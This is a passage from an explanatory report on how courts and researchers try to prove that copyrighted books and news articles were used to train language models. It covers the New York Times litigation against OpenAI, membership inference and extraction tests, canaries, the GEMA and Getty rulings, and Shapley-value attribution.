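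A match like that proves that the words are in the training data, but not that the model wrote them because of the document on the screen. Dozens of biographies may contain the same phrase, or the model may have assembled it from patterns of wording it learned elsewhere. The review describes the process as attributing "memorised content", which is too strong for a span of nine words, because researchers usually require about 50 tokens before they call text memorised. Liu and colleagues themselves caution against inferring that the retrieved documents caused the output. In the deletion experiment described earlier, a search of the original data would have found a perfect match even for the sequences that models could complete without the matching copies.

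Failing to find a match proves even less, because the search finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) includes a preliminary test of OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Changing "total" to "amount" throughout a program doesn't affect how it runs, but each changed name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace beat a rival method called HST on snippets of 7 tokens. Beyond 15 tokens, it fell behind by 29.7 to 45.3 points on mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 100% if the true source always ranks first and 50% if it always ranks second. The longer snippets contained more renamed variables, which broke them into short fragments that many programs share.

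### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York is the fullest example of a court ordering access to secret training data. A judicial panel combined twelve cases there under Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025, according to *Privilege Preserved*, a note by the law firm Sterne Kessler. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang has decided many of the disputes over evidence.

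Much of what is public about the search for training data comes from a motion for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed on 9 July. The plaintiffs are The New York Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. The motion is one side's account, and many of its most important passages are redacted.

The Times sued in December 2023. Two months later its requests included a complete list of every item in the training data, and OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the data instead. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently. Wang therefore ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could run searches on laptops that OpenAI supplied.

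The plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all their programs and search results on one of the machines. But according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a change the Times had requested to the machine's setup wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage, and the searches only had to be run again. In both accounts, the plaintiffs were keeping their results on hardware that OpenAI controlled. The two sides then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

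The motion alleges that most of this was unnecessary. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles as part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to deal with models reproducing copyrighted text. They say the full facts emerged only in April 2026, when OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco testified for a second time, after the court had found him ill-prepared for the first. They also acknowledge that OpenAI handed over some of the Giraffe datasets in June 2025, nine months after the sandbox hearing. They say OpenAI had "pruned" certain versions, keeping the Times articles that a model was likely to reproduce and removing the others. If so, an article's absence from those versions would be poor evidence that it was absent from the training data.

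OpenAI opposed the motion in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on producing evidence. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI also accused the publishers of mischaracterising events and treating routine practice as misconduct. In an earlier filing, which the motion quotes, OpenAI had argued that the Giraffe tool didn't do what the plaintiffs were asking for. That could be true if the tool was built to find a fixed list of articles rather than any text a user enters. But the plaintiffs were asking about their own articles, so the distinction helps OpenAI only if the tool couldn't find those.

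OpenAI's September 2024 statement may also have been accurate but described a situation the company could change. The paper on infini-gram, the search engine underneath OLMoTrace, had appeared in January 2024 and reported indexing 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one large server.

There is no sign yet of a decision on the July motion. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, and OpenAI's own list of developments up to 30 October 2026 includes no ruling on the July motion. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the main question of fair use was also still open.

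Most of the sanctions the publishers want concern ChatGPT's conversation logs. For the training data, they ask only for their costs, including the time spent in the sandbox, and not for a finding that OpenAI trained on their articles. They may feel little need for that finding, because OpenAI acknowledges in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it trained on news articles, both in a filtered version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's public collection of billions of web pages, and in new datasets it built from other sites.

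The brief still refers to the "alleged" use of the works in the suit. Rijo puts the number of works at 10.8 million, and the publishers want damages for each article. Sterne Kessler gives the statutory range as $200 to $150,000 per work, depending on how culpable the infringer was. If every article counted as a separate work, even the lowest figure would come to about $2.2 billion, so the number of articles a search can find matters a great deal.

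Part of the data at issue for the book authors in the same litigation is gone. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) alleges that OpenAI employees began downloading books from the pirate site Library Genesis in 2018. According to the memorandum, OpenAI called the resulting datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" internally, then renamed them "Books1" and "Books2" in its GPT-3 paper. OpenAI deleted both datasets before anybody sued and gave "non-use" as the reason. This presumably meant that it had stopped using them, since the GPT-3 paper lists both as training data.

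When the authors asked for more detail about why OpenAI deleted the datasets, the company replied that its communications with its lawyers were confidential. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had given up that protection, and ordered it to produce its 2022 communications about the deletion. Judge Stein set the order aside on 6 February 2026. He held that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, and that a company can deny wilful infringement without putting its lawyers' advice in issue. The authors can therefore establish that OpenAI deleted the datasets, but not what its lawyers said about it. They planned a separate motion on whether OpenAI should be penalised for the deletion.

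Nobody can search the deleted datasets for a particular novel unless another copy of the data is found. The Class Plaintiffs instead rely on evidence of the downloads, and they state that OpenAI does not dispute copying their works. If a developer did dispute the copying, a catalogue of what the pirate site offered at the time of the downloads might be the next best evidence.

### Where records fail

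Even a developer that deletes nothing can lose track of a work. If an article exists on many sites, a search by address may miss it while a search by text finds it. But the text search doesn't show where the developer got the article. If a news agency's report appears on a hundred newspaper sites and the developer has a licence that covers one of them, the agency would need the crawl record as well as the text to show which copy the developer took.

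Preprocessing can also cause a text search to miss an article that is in the training data. Extraction software may drop a byline or run two paragraphs together, filters may delete short lines, and privacy tools may replace names with placeholders. An expert can reduce the problem by running the claimant's article through the developer's pipeline and searching for the output, but this requires the same version of every program the developer used. Otherwise, the expert can count shared runs of words, as deduplication software does, but the parties will dispute how many are enough to establish a match.

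Synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated, is harder to trace. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages and then train on the rewritten versions. An auditor can trace a passage back to the original page if the developer recorded which page went into each prompt, but not if the developer recorded only that a model wrote the passage. Tracing also fails when a developer trains on answers from another company's model without giving it any source text. Whatever that model had learned from the dolphin story would be in its answers, but the provenance records, if they exist, belong to the other company.

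Missing logs can sometimes be replaced by rebuilding the dataset. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls online, so an expert with the filtering code, settings and random seed could in principle rebuild a dataset the developer has lost. The result may differ from the original if even one classifier is missing, and private collections can't be rebuilt this way. If the dataset can't be rebuilt, the claimant can test only the model itself.

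## Testing whether a work was in the training data

A test on the model has to infer what was in the training data from the model's behaviour. Membership inference looks for statistical signs that a text was in the data, while extraction tries to make the model output the text. Extraction succeeds much less often, but a success is far stronger evidence. Judges have so far focused mainly on copied outputs.

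### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues described an early version of this test in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained a second model to recognise differences between a target model's predictions on its training records and its predictions on other records. They tried this on models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of their datasets contained hospital discharge records. They were concerned about privacy, because even the fact that someone appears in a hospital's data may be secret.

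Litigants would like to use the same method to prove copying. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, set it out as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the work. The tester computes a signal from the model, usually its loss on the work, and chooses a threshold. If the loss is below the threshold, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and reports that the developer used the work. For a work $x$, a model $f$, a loss $\ell$ and a threshold $\tau$, the false positive rate is

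$$\text{FPR} = \Pr[\ell(f,x) < \tau \mid \text{the developer trained } f \text{ without } x].$$

Loss is a sensible signal because training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its training data. But loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A model may have a lower loss on a routine football report it was not trained on than on an odd poem it was trained on. Newer tests account for this by training reference models, some with the work and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles more.

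Even when a test has a low false positive rate, about half the works it flags may not have been in the training data. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 works, and the developer trained on 50 of them. The test catches 20% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10 works that were in the training data (20% of 50) and 9.5 that weren't (1% of 950). The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Every row assumes that the test catches 20% of the works used in training.

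| Works used, out of 1,000 | False positive rate | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 10 | 9.5 | 51% |
| 50 | 2% | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.95 | 91% |
| 500 | 1% | 100 | 5 | 95% |

With a 1% false positive rate and 50 used works, a hit on its own barely meets the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". If the true rate is 2%, a hit falls well short of that standard. The value of a hit therefore depends on the false positive rate and on how many of the works the developer used, and a claimant usually knows neither. The test also misses 40 of the 50 used works, so a developer can't rely on a negative result to show that it left a work out of the training data.

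### Why nobody can measure the false positive rate

To measure the test's false positive rate for one novel, an expert would have to train many versions of the model without the novel and count how often the test still reported a hit. Researchers do this with small models whose training data they control. Outsiders can't do it for ChatGPT because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and each training run would be enormously expensive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a claimant can't put an upper limit on the false positive rate, and that membership inference therefore can't prove that a model was trained on an arbitrary work.

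Testers usually estimate the false positive rate by running the test on other works known not to be in the training data and counting the false hits. This measures how often one model produces false hits across many works, but the rate they need is how often models trained without the disputed work would produce a false hit on it. The two rates can be very different. Zhang and colleagues imagine a disputed work that would, by chance, have a low loss on half of all models not trained on it, while every other unused work always has a high loss. If the test counts a low loss as a hit, the tester would find no false hits among the other works and report a rate of zero, although the true rate for the disputed work is 50%.

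Suitable works for the comparison are also hard to find. Articles published after the model's training data ends mention events that the training data doesn't cover, which makes them look unfamiliar. An older article could then look familiar by comparison even if the developer never used it. Some researchers reduce this problem by comparing texts from the month before the cutoff with texts from the month after. This helps only with works published around that time, and even then the developer may have collected the source a year earlier or kept adding data after the official cutoff.

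Tests also often flag unused items that closely resemble used ones, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagine an auditor who presents a positive result to a jury, and a defendant who replies by showing how often the test fails on similar items. This reply would be especially effective against a news publisher, since many outlets report the same events in similar words. If Google had trained only on a rival's version of the dolphin story, a test might well flag Like Company's version.

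A developer could supply a much better comparison group. OpenAI says in its brief against the book authors that it sets aside part of the data it collects and never trains on it, so that it can measure how well a model predicts unfamiliar text. If OpenAI chose that part at random, it would resemble the training data in date, style and subject. But a court that could order OpenAI to hand over the data it set aside could also order a search of the training data, which would make the statistical test unnecessary.

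Better methods haven't solved the problem for large models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest known tests, which uses reference models, on language models of up to a billion weights. Under realistic conditions, its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen text from the training data above a randomly chosen text that wasn't in it, so random guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, many of the results for individual texts were no more consistent than coin flips. An average score of 0.7 may be useful in privacy research, but a novelist needs a reliable result for one book and one model.

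Zhang and colleagues' argument means an expert can't justifiably tell a court that there is only a 1% chance of a hit if the developer didn't train on the work. A hit still has some value as evidence. Courts routinely consider evidence with an unknown error rate, and a hit might help persuade a judge to order disclosure of the training data.

### Pooling weak signals across a dataset

A publisher with thousands of articles can test them together, which is called dataset inference. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) combined many weak signals that a text was in the training data into one score, then compared the average score of the suspect texts with that of similar texts known not to have been used in training. On the open Pythia models, whose training data is public, the method identified the datasets used in training with no false positives.

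Pooling works because chance differences between texts average out. If the suspect texts score 0.1 standard deviations higher than the others, and there are $n$ texts in each group, then the difference measured in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2/n}}.$$

With ten texts in each group, $z$ is 0.2, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 1,000 it is 2.2, and with 5,000 it is 5, which would be very unlikely by chance. But pooling also magnifies every other difference between the groups. If the suspect articles are slightly shorter or better edited than the comparison texts, and this raises their scores by 0.1 standard deviations, then 5,000 articles will also give a $z$ of 5 for a model that was trained on none of them.

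Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts for comparison. Drafts have the same author as the finished work and usually cover the same subject. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article is normally more polished than its drafts, so it may be more predictable even to a model that wasn't trained on it.

Their more serious objection is that publishing a book changes the text on other websites. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its data and trains only on Wikipedia and similar sites. The published text would still be more predictable to the model than a version about Leo Osborne, because encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites all mention Harry Potter. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to rewrite all of those pages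 to use the other name and train the model again. Dataset inference may therefore detect a book's fame rather than its presence in the training data, though the problem is smaller for obscure works that nobody discusses.

### Random canaries

A claimant can avoid these problems by planting a random text before the developer collects the data. Zhang and colleagues describe how a news site could do this. For each article, the site draws a random string from a list of equally likely ones and hides it in the page's code, where readers won't see it. Later, an expert computes the model's loss on every string on the list and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the list has 1,000 strings and the planted one ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000, meaning that the string would have had at most a one in a thousand chance of ranking first if the model had not trained on it.

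The proof needs no retraining. Take any model that the planted string couldn't have affected. That model ranks the 1,000 strings in some order, perhaps a very peculiar one, but only one string can be first. Since the site drew its string at random, the chance that it drew that one is 1/1,000. The same reasoning applies to a string among the top $k$ of $N$:

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

Choosing the string at random makes it very unlikely to be one the model already happens to favour. It also avoids the Harry Potter problem, provided the string is meaningless and nobody quotes it.

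A site can also combine many canaries. Suppose it plants an independent one in each of 200 articles. If the developer used none of the articles, about two canaries should rank in the top 1% of their lists by chance, and twelve or more would do so only about once in a million times. Finding twelve or more would be good evidence that the developer trained on at least some of the site's pages, though it would not show which ones.

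The statistics are sound only if the site drew the strings at random and didn't change its choice later. A defendant would certainly question this, and the site could answer by depositing a hash of the full list and the chosen strings with a third party before publishing. Another site that copies the page's code may also copy the canary. A hit would then show that the developer trained on the string, but not that it took the string from the publisher's site.

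The bigger practical difficulty is getting the model to memorize the canary. Text extraction software may delete hidden text before training. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions. They could detect longer ones repeated 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.75, but a developer's deduplication software is likely to remove such repetitions. An expert also needs access to token probabilities to rank the strings. Adding a canary also doesn't help with copies that a developer has already collected.

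Watermarking spreads the random signal through the text itself. In one scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher uses software to write or rewrite its text with a slight preference for green words. If a model trains on enough of this text, its own output may also contain more green words than chance would produce. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the signal when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. No single publisher supplies close to 5% of a large model's pretraining data, so the method looks more useful for detecting text used in fine-tuning. It also requires writers to let software choose some of their words, which few novelists would accept.

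### Extraction and its probability

Extraction also works as a hypothesis test, and it doesn't require any planning before publication. The null hypothesis would have to explain how a model without the passage in its data produced the passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues give a rough limit for the chance of this. If an expert tries $|P|$ prompts, and $|U|$ different continuations would be about equally plausible, then

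$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|P|}{|U|}.$$

If a passage has 50 tokens, with just two plausible choices for each, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible passages. Even after five million prompts, the chance of a model producing the right one by luck would be about one in 200 million. This estimate doesn't hold if the text is predictable, such as a list of numbers, or if the prompt already contains it. So researchers want long, unusual passages and count only the words that the model adds.

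A successful extraction rules out luck, but it does not identify the source. In the deletion experiment described earlier, models trained without the exact copies could still complete many passages. A model could have learned a few sentences of a novel from a review that quoted them, but several consecutive pages are much harder to explain unless the training data included a copy of the book, authorised or not.

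Extraction is often a matter of probability, because a chatbot normally picks each token partly at random. With an open-weight model, an expert can calculate the probability of a passage directly. She gives the model the preceding text, reads off the probability $p_i$ of each token in the real continuation, and multiplies them:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}.$$

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce the whole passage in about 61% of attempts. At 0.9, it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 about once in $10^{15}$. If the passage has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a passage with a probability of one in 200 takes about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. An expert who reports only that a passage "can be extracted" therefore omits how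 many attempts it takes, which the judge needs to know.

*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan et al., 2025) applies this calculation to whole books. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce in at least half of all attempts covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*. An average over many books would hide this difference, which matters a great deal to the two novelists. An expert testing a closed chatbot can only prompt it repeatedly and count the successes, so she will probably miss any passage that has a one-in-a-million chance of being reproduced.

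### Copied outputs in the American cases

Richard Kadrey, the author of *Sandman Slim*, was one of thirteen authors who sued Meta in California. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. He noted that Llama would not reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to bring out training data. (Other evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, from training with and without certain books, concerned influence.)

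The 50-word figure applies only to those books and those prompts. It is not a legal limit below which copying is allowed, and it wouldn't hold for a plaintiff whose book Llama can reproduce at length. It also wasn't evidence of whether the books were in the training data, because no extraction was needed to show that Meta had used them.

OpenAI made much more extensive use of such evidence in September 2026, in its requests for judgment without a trial in the New York litigation. Its two briefs, one against the book authors and one against the news publishers, report these results:

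| | Authors' books | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations in the sample | 20 million | 20 million |
| Copied passages found by OpenAI's expert | 14 | 24 |
| Longest passage found in users' conversations | 122 words | 43 words |
| Prompts tried by the claimants' experts | Over 5.3 million | Over 250 million |
| What those prompts produced | At most 1,899 consecutive words | Partial copies of under 2.6% of the works |

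In the books case, OpenAI's expert searched 95 million outputs from the 20 million conversations and found 14 copied passages. OpenAI gives the rate of copying as 0.00007%, which is the number of passages divided by the number of conversations. Dividing by outputs would give about 0.000015%. Twelve of the 14 passages had 32 words or fewer, so they fall short of the usual 50-token minimum for an extraction. The authors' side examined a sample of 108 million conversations and found 31 copied passages.

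OpenAI argues that these figures show ChatGPT is no substitute for the books. It attributes the rare cases to passages that appear many times on the web, for instance in book reviews. It says the authors' experiments tried to "brute force" the models with prompts made up almost entirely of text from the books and an instruction to continue. The longest result, from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, was 0.62% of the novel.

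The 1,899 words are evidence that the model retained the passage, because they are about fifty times the usual minimum for an extraction and no amount of prompting would produce them by luck. The prompts supplied earlier passages, but the model had to produce the continuation. For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI doesn't dispute that it trained some of its models on one or more of the authors' books, so the result matters more for determining what the models retain than for proving that a book was in the training data. Class Plaintiffs argue that training encoded the authors' word choice, turns of phrase and characters in the models. The 1,899 words support that claim for one passage, but not for the other 193 books in their motion.

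Much of the disagreement is about what to count. A search of users' conversations measures how often people received copied text, which depends on what they asked for and what OpenAI blocked. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and checks outputs against an index of passages that its tests found the models were likely to reproduce. The index is therefore itself evidence of memorisation.

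A tiny rate can also amount to a fairly large number of copied passages. Judge Wang put the total of retained consumer conversations in the tens of billions, MediaPost reports. At the rate OpenAI found in the books case, every ten billion conversations would include about 7,000 copied passages. That rate is based on a count of only 14, so the real figure could easily be 4,000 or 12,000. Most of the passages would be short, and whether reproducing 30 words from a novel infringes copyright is a separate question.

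The news figures need similar care. OpenAI says that its expert got no copied text from 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen articles. When he used "adversarial" prompts on 19 articles, he got an average of 2.3% of their text. The publishers' experts used model versions and settings that ordinary users can't get, yet they drew text from less than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each. But the Times alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.5% of those would be about 150,000. The same result can support both OpenAI's claim that copying is exceptional and the publishers' claim that it happened on a large scale.

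### The publishers' objections to the sample

In their July sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs challenge the sample of 20 million conversations itself. They had asked for 120 million conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024, and say they accepted fewer because OpenAI exaggerated how hard it was to search its logs. They also accuse the company of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, some of them after Wang had ordered it to preserve everything. In *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), the Daily News's lawyer, Steven Lieberman, says the court should punish the company for "hiding and destroying evidence".

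According to the motion, OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The motion gives a total of more than two million, or 10% of the sample, although these two figures add up to somewhat less. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. OpenAI also made 19 billion redactions with an AI tool, and Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say it still hides names and web addresses they need for their searches.

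Of these problems, the redactions could affect the count most, because deleting a name from the middle of a copied sentence leaves two short fragments that a search for exact text may miss. The replacements alone can't plausibly have hidden widespread copying. OpenAI's expert found 24 copied news passages, or about one in 800,000 conversations. Even if copying had been ten times as frequent in the missing 10%, an intact sample would have contained about 46. The missing web searches matter for claims about retrieval, but not for claims about what is memorised in the weights.

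The publishers' best point may be that OpenAI's filter against copied text was already running when ChatGPT produced many of the conversations. Bloomberg Law reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million older logs from before it introduced the filter. Those logs and the original sample would total 108 million, the size of the collection that the authors' side searched. If it is the same collection, adding the unfiltered conversations did not reveal widespread copying of the authors' books. But the two sides' experts may have defined a match differently, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

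OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in October, when it opposed the publishers' own request for judgment. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that the court has not yet ruled. The publishers aren't yet asking for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that they consider those claims against OpenAI premature until the court decides on sanctions. To prove that OpenAI trained on their articles, the publishers compare texts. The Times and the Daily News group count an article only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words.

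Searches for exact text also miss outputs that may infringe without copying sentences. In October 2025 Judge Stein ruled only that the authors' claims about ChatGPT's outputs could proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he relied on two outputs about Martin's novels as examples of substantial similarity. A detailed summary can reuse a novel's plot and characters, but OpenAI's count of copied passages wouldn't include it. Such a summary is poor evidence that the model was trained on the novel, since a model could write one from reviews and encyclopedia articles.

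### Whether the weights are a copy

In November 2025, two European courts with very different evidence before them reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether a model contains the works it was trained on.

In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had output the lyrics in response to simple prompts, sometimes with mistakes. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. It argued that the models store only what they have learned from the data as a whole, and that users cause any copying through their prompts. The Regional Court held that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues make essentially the same argument for extraction, but they use a formula.

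The court then held that the models themselves contained copies. EU law covers reproduction "in any form", and the judges considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as numbers spread across the weights, since a user could make them readable with simple prompts. They also rejected OpenAI's reliance on the text and data mining exception, which allows copying in order to analyse texts, because in their view a model that retains the lyrics goes beyond analysis. They held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because its users had asked only simple questions. This first-instance judgment was open to appeal when the court gave it.

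In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs. That left a claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could count as an "article" under the statute. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

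Getty argued that making the model would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain, and that this was enough. It did not argue that the weights stored its pictures, so the judge didn't have to weigh extraction evidence of the kind GEMA presented. Some early versions of the model did generate pictures with distorted Getty watermarks, which won Getty a narrow victory on trade marks. The watermarks are good evidence that the training data included some of Getty's pictures, but not that the weights hold any particular one. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

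A court could accept the reasoning in both cases and still have to decide how easily a work must come out of a model before the model counts as a copy. Lemley and Cooper propose a functional test based on whether people can get the work out of the model in practice, regardless of the form in which the weights hold it. This fits the US Copyright Act, which defines copies as material objects from which a work can be perceived or reproduced, directly or with the help of a machine. For example, a compressed music file is a copy even though nobody can hear the song by reading its bytes.

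Lemley and Cooper ask how easily a book can be extracted from a model, not just whether it can be. A language model typically gives some probability, however small, to every sequence of words, so if any chance of extraction were enough, every model would contain every book, even those not yet written. By their test, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B are probably a copy of the first Harry Potter book, which the model recited almost in full, but not of *Sandman Slim*.

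*A Game of Thrones* falls between these two. OpenAI's models produced 1,899 consecutive words of it, but only after an expert had fed them passages from the authors' books and tried millions of prompts. A court applying the functional test would want to know how much of the novel the expert had to supply, how many attempts that passage took, and whether an ordinary user could have done the same. It might then find that the weights contain a copy of the passage but not of the novel. Under this test, the answer also depends on the extraction methods available, so a better method could make a model count as a copy of a book even though its weights had not changed.

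## Measuring influence by retraining the model

An expert who gets a model to reproduce a long passage from a book has shown what the model retains, but not how it would have behaved without the book. The most direct way to find that out is to retrain the model without the book and compare the two versions. Researchers call this an ablation.

Every method that uses less computation, including the gradient-based estimates that need no retraining, is designed to predict the result of retraining the model without certain data. Researchers therefore test these methods by retraining models, usually small ones, and checking the predictions against the results. But there are many ways to leave data out, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same article's influence.

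### Removing one document or several

The simplest version is leave-one-out, which removes a single item from the training data. Suppose three news sites reported a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, a developer trained a model on all three articles, and any one of them was enough for the model to learn about the plan. The model scores 1 if it can describe the plan and 0 if it can't. Removing any one article leaves the score at 1, so each article has a leave-one-out influence of 0. Removing all three lowers the score to 0, so as a group they have an influence of 1.

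Both results are correct. An expert who tested only one article at a time could truthfully tell a court that no single article made a difference, even though the model learned about the plan only from those articles.

Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose one article names the aquarium the singer had in mind, another gives its location, and the model needs both to answer where the dolphins would live. If either article is removed, the retrained model can't answer, so each article scores 1 and the scores add up to 2 for a single answer. A collecting society that paid publishers by leave-one-out scores would pay twice here and not at all in the first example.

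The expert also has to decide whether to replace the data she removes. If an auditor removes one employer's records from a hiring model's training data, the retrained model has fewer records to train on and may behave differently for that reason alone. She could add other employers' records in their place, but then she would be measuring the effect of swapping one set of records for another. This choice matters a great deal when the removed data is every book in the training set, but hardly at all when it is one novel among millions of documents.

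### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group, handles both examples. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ items that share the credit, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score after training on a subset $S$ of them, along with any background data. The Shapley value of item $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

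The bracket is the difference that $i$ makes when added to $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the items in $S$ come before $i$ if all the items arrive in random order. So the formula gives the average difference $i$ makes when it arrives.

The model learns about the plan from whichever of the three interchangeable articles comes first, and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3. With the two articles that the model needs together, whichever comes second makes the model able to answer, so each gets 1/2. The values always add up to the effect of the whole group, which makes them suitable for dividing a payment.

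Computing Shapley values exactly means training a model on every subset of the data. For the thirteen authors who sued Meta, that would be $2^{13}$, or 8,192, models. Ghorbani and Zou, who applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019, sampled random orders of the data instead, but this still requires far too many training runs for a large language model.

The result also depends on what counts as a separate item, and there is no mathematical way to decide which choice is fairer. For example, if one publisher has a single copy of an article on the web and a rival has nine copies on mirror sites, the rival gets 90% of the credit when each copy counts as an item and 50% when each publisher does.

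Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use a different kind of average. The researchers trained a very large number of small image classifiers, each on a random subset of the data, and recorded how each one handled a given test image. They then fitted a formula that predicts the result from the list of included items:

$$\hat f(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is roughly the average effect of including item $i$ when some of the other data is missing, and it depends on how much is missing. In the dolphin example, an article makes a difference only if the subset contains neither of the other two, so if each subset includes a share $\alpha$ of the data, the article's weight is about $(1-\alpha)^2$.

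| Share of the data in each subset | Weight of each dolphin article |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 |

An expert could therefore make the same article look irrelevant or decisive by choosing the size of the subsets. The Shapley value is 1/3 because it averages over all sizes instead of using one, but averaging is also a choice. A developer might object that nobody would train a model on 10% of its data.

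Random subsets also provide the usual test for cheaper methods, the linear datamodelling score (LDS). The tester draws subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, trains a model on each, and records the actual results $f(S_j)$. The method under test supplies a score for every item, and adding up the scores of the items in a subset gives its prediction $\hat f(S_j)$. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

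$$\text{LDS} = \rho\bigl([f(S_1),\dots,f(S_m)],\ [\hat f(S_1),\dots,\hat f(S_m)]\bigr).$$

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. Since only the order counts, a method could exaggerate every effect tenfold and still score 1. Adding up scores also works badly when items overlap. If a method gave each dolphin article the same positive score, and each subset had a 50% chance of including each article, its LDS would be only about 0.6. It would predict that two articles have more effect than one, when two have the same effect as one.

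### The "but for" test and its alternatives

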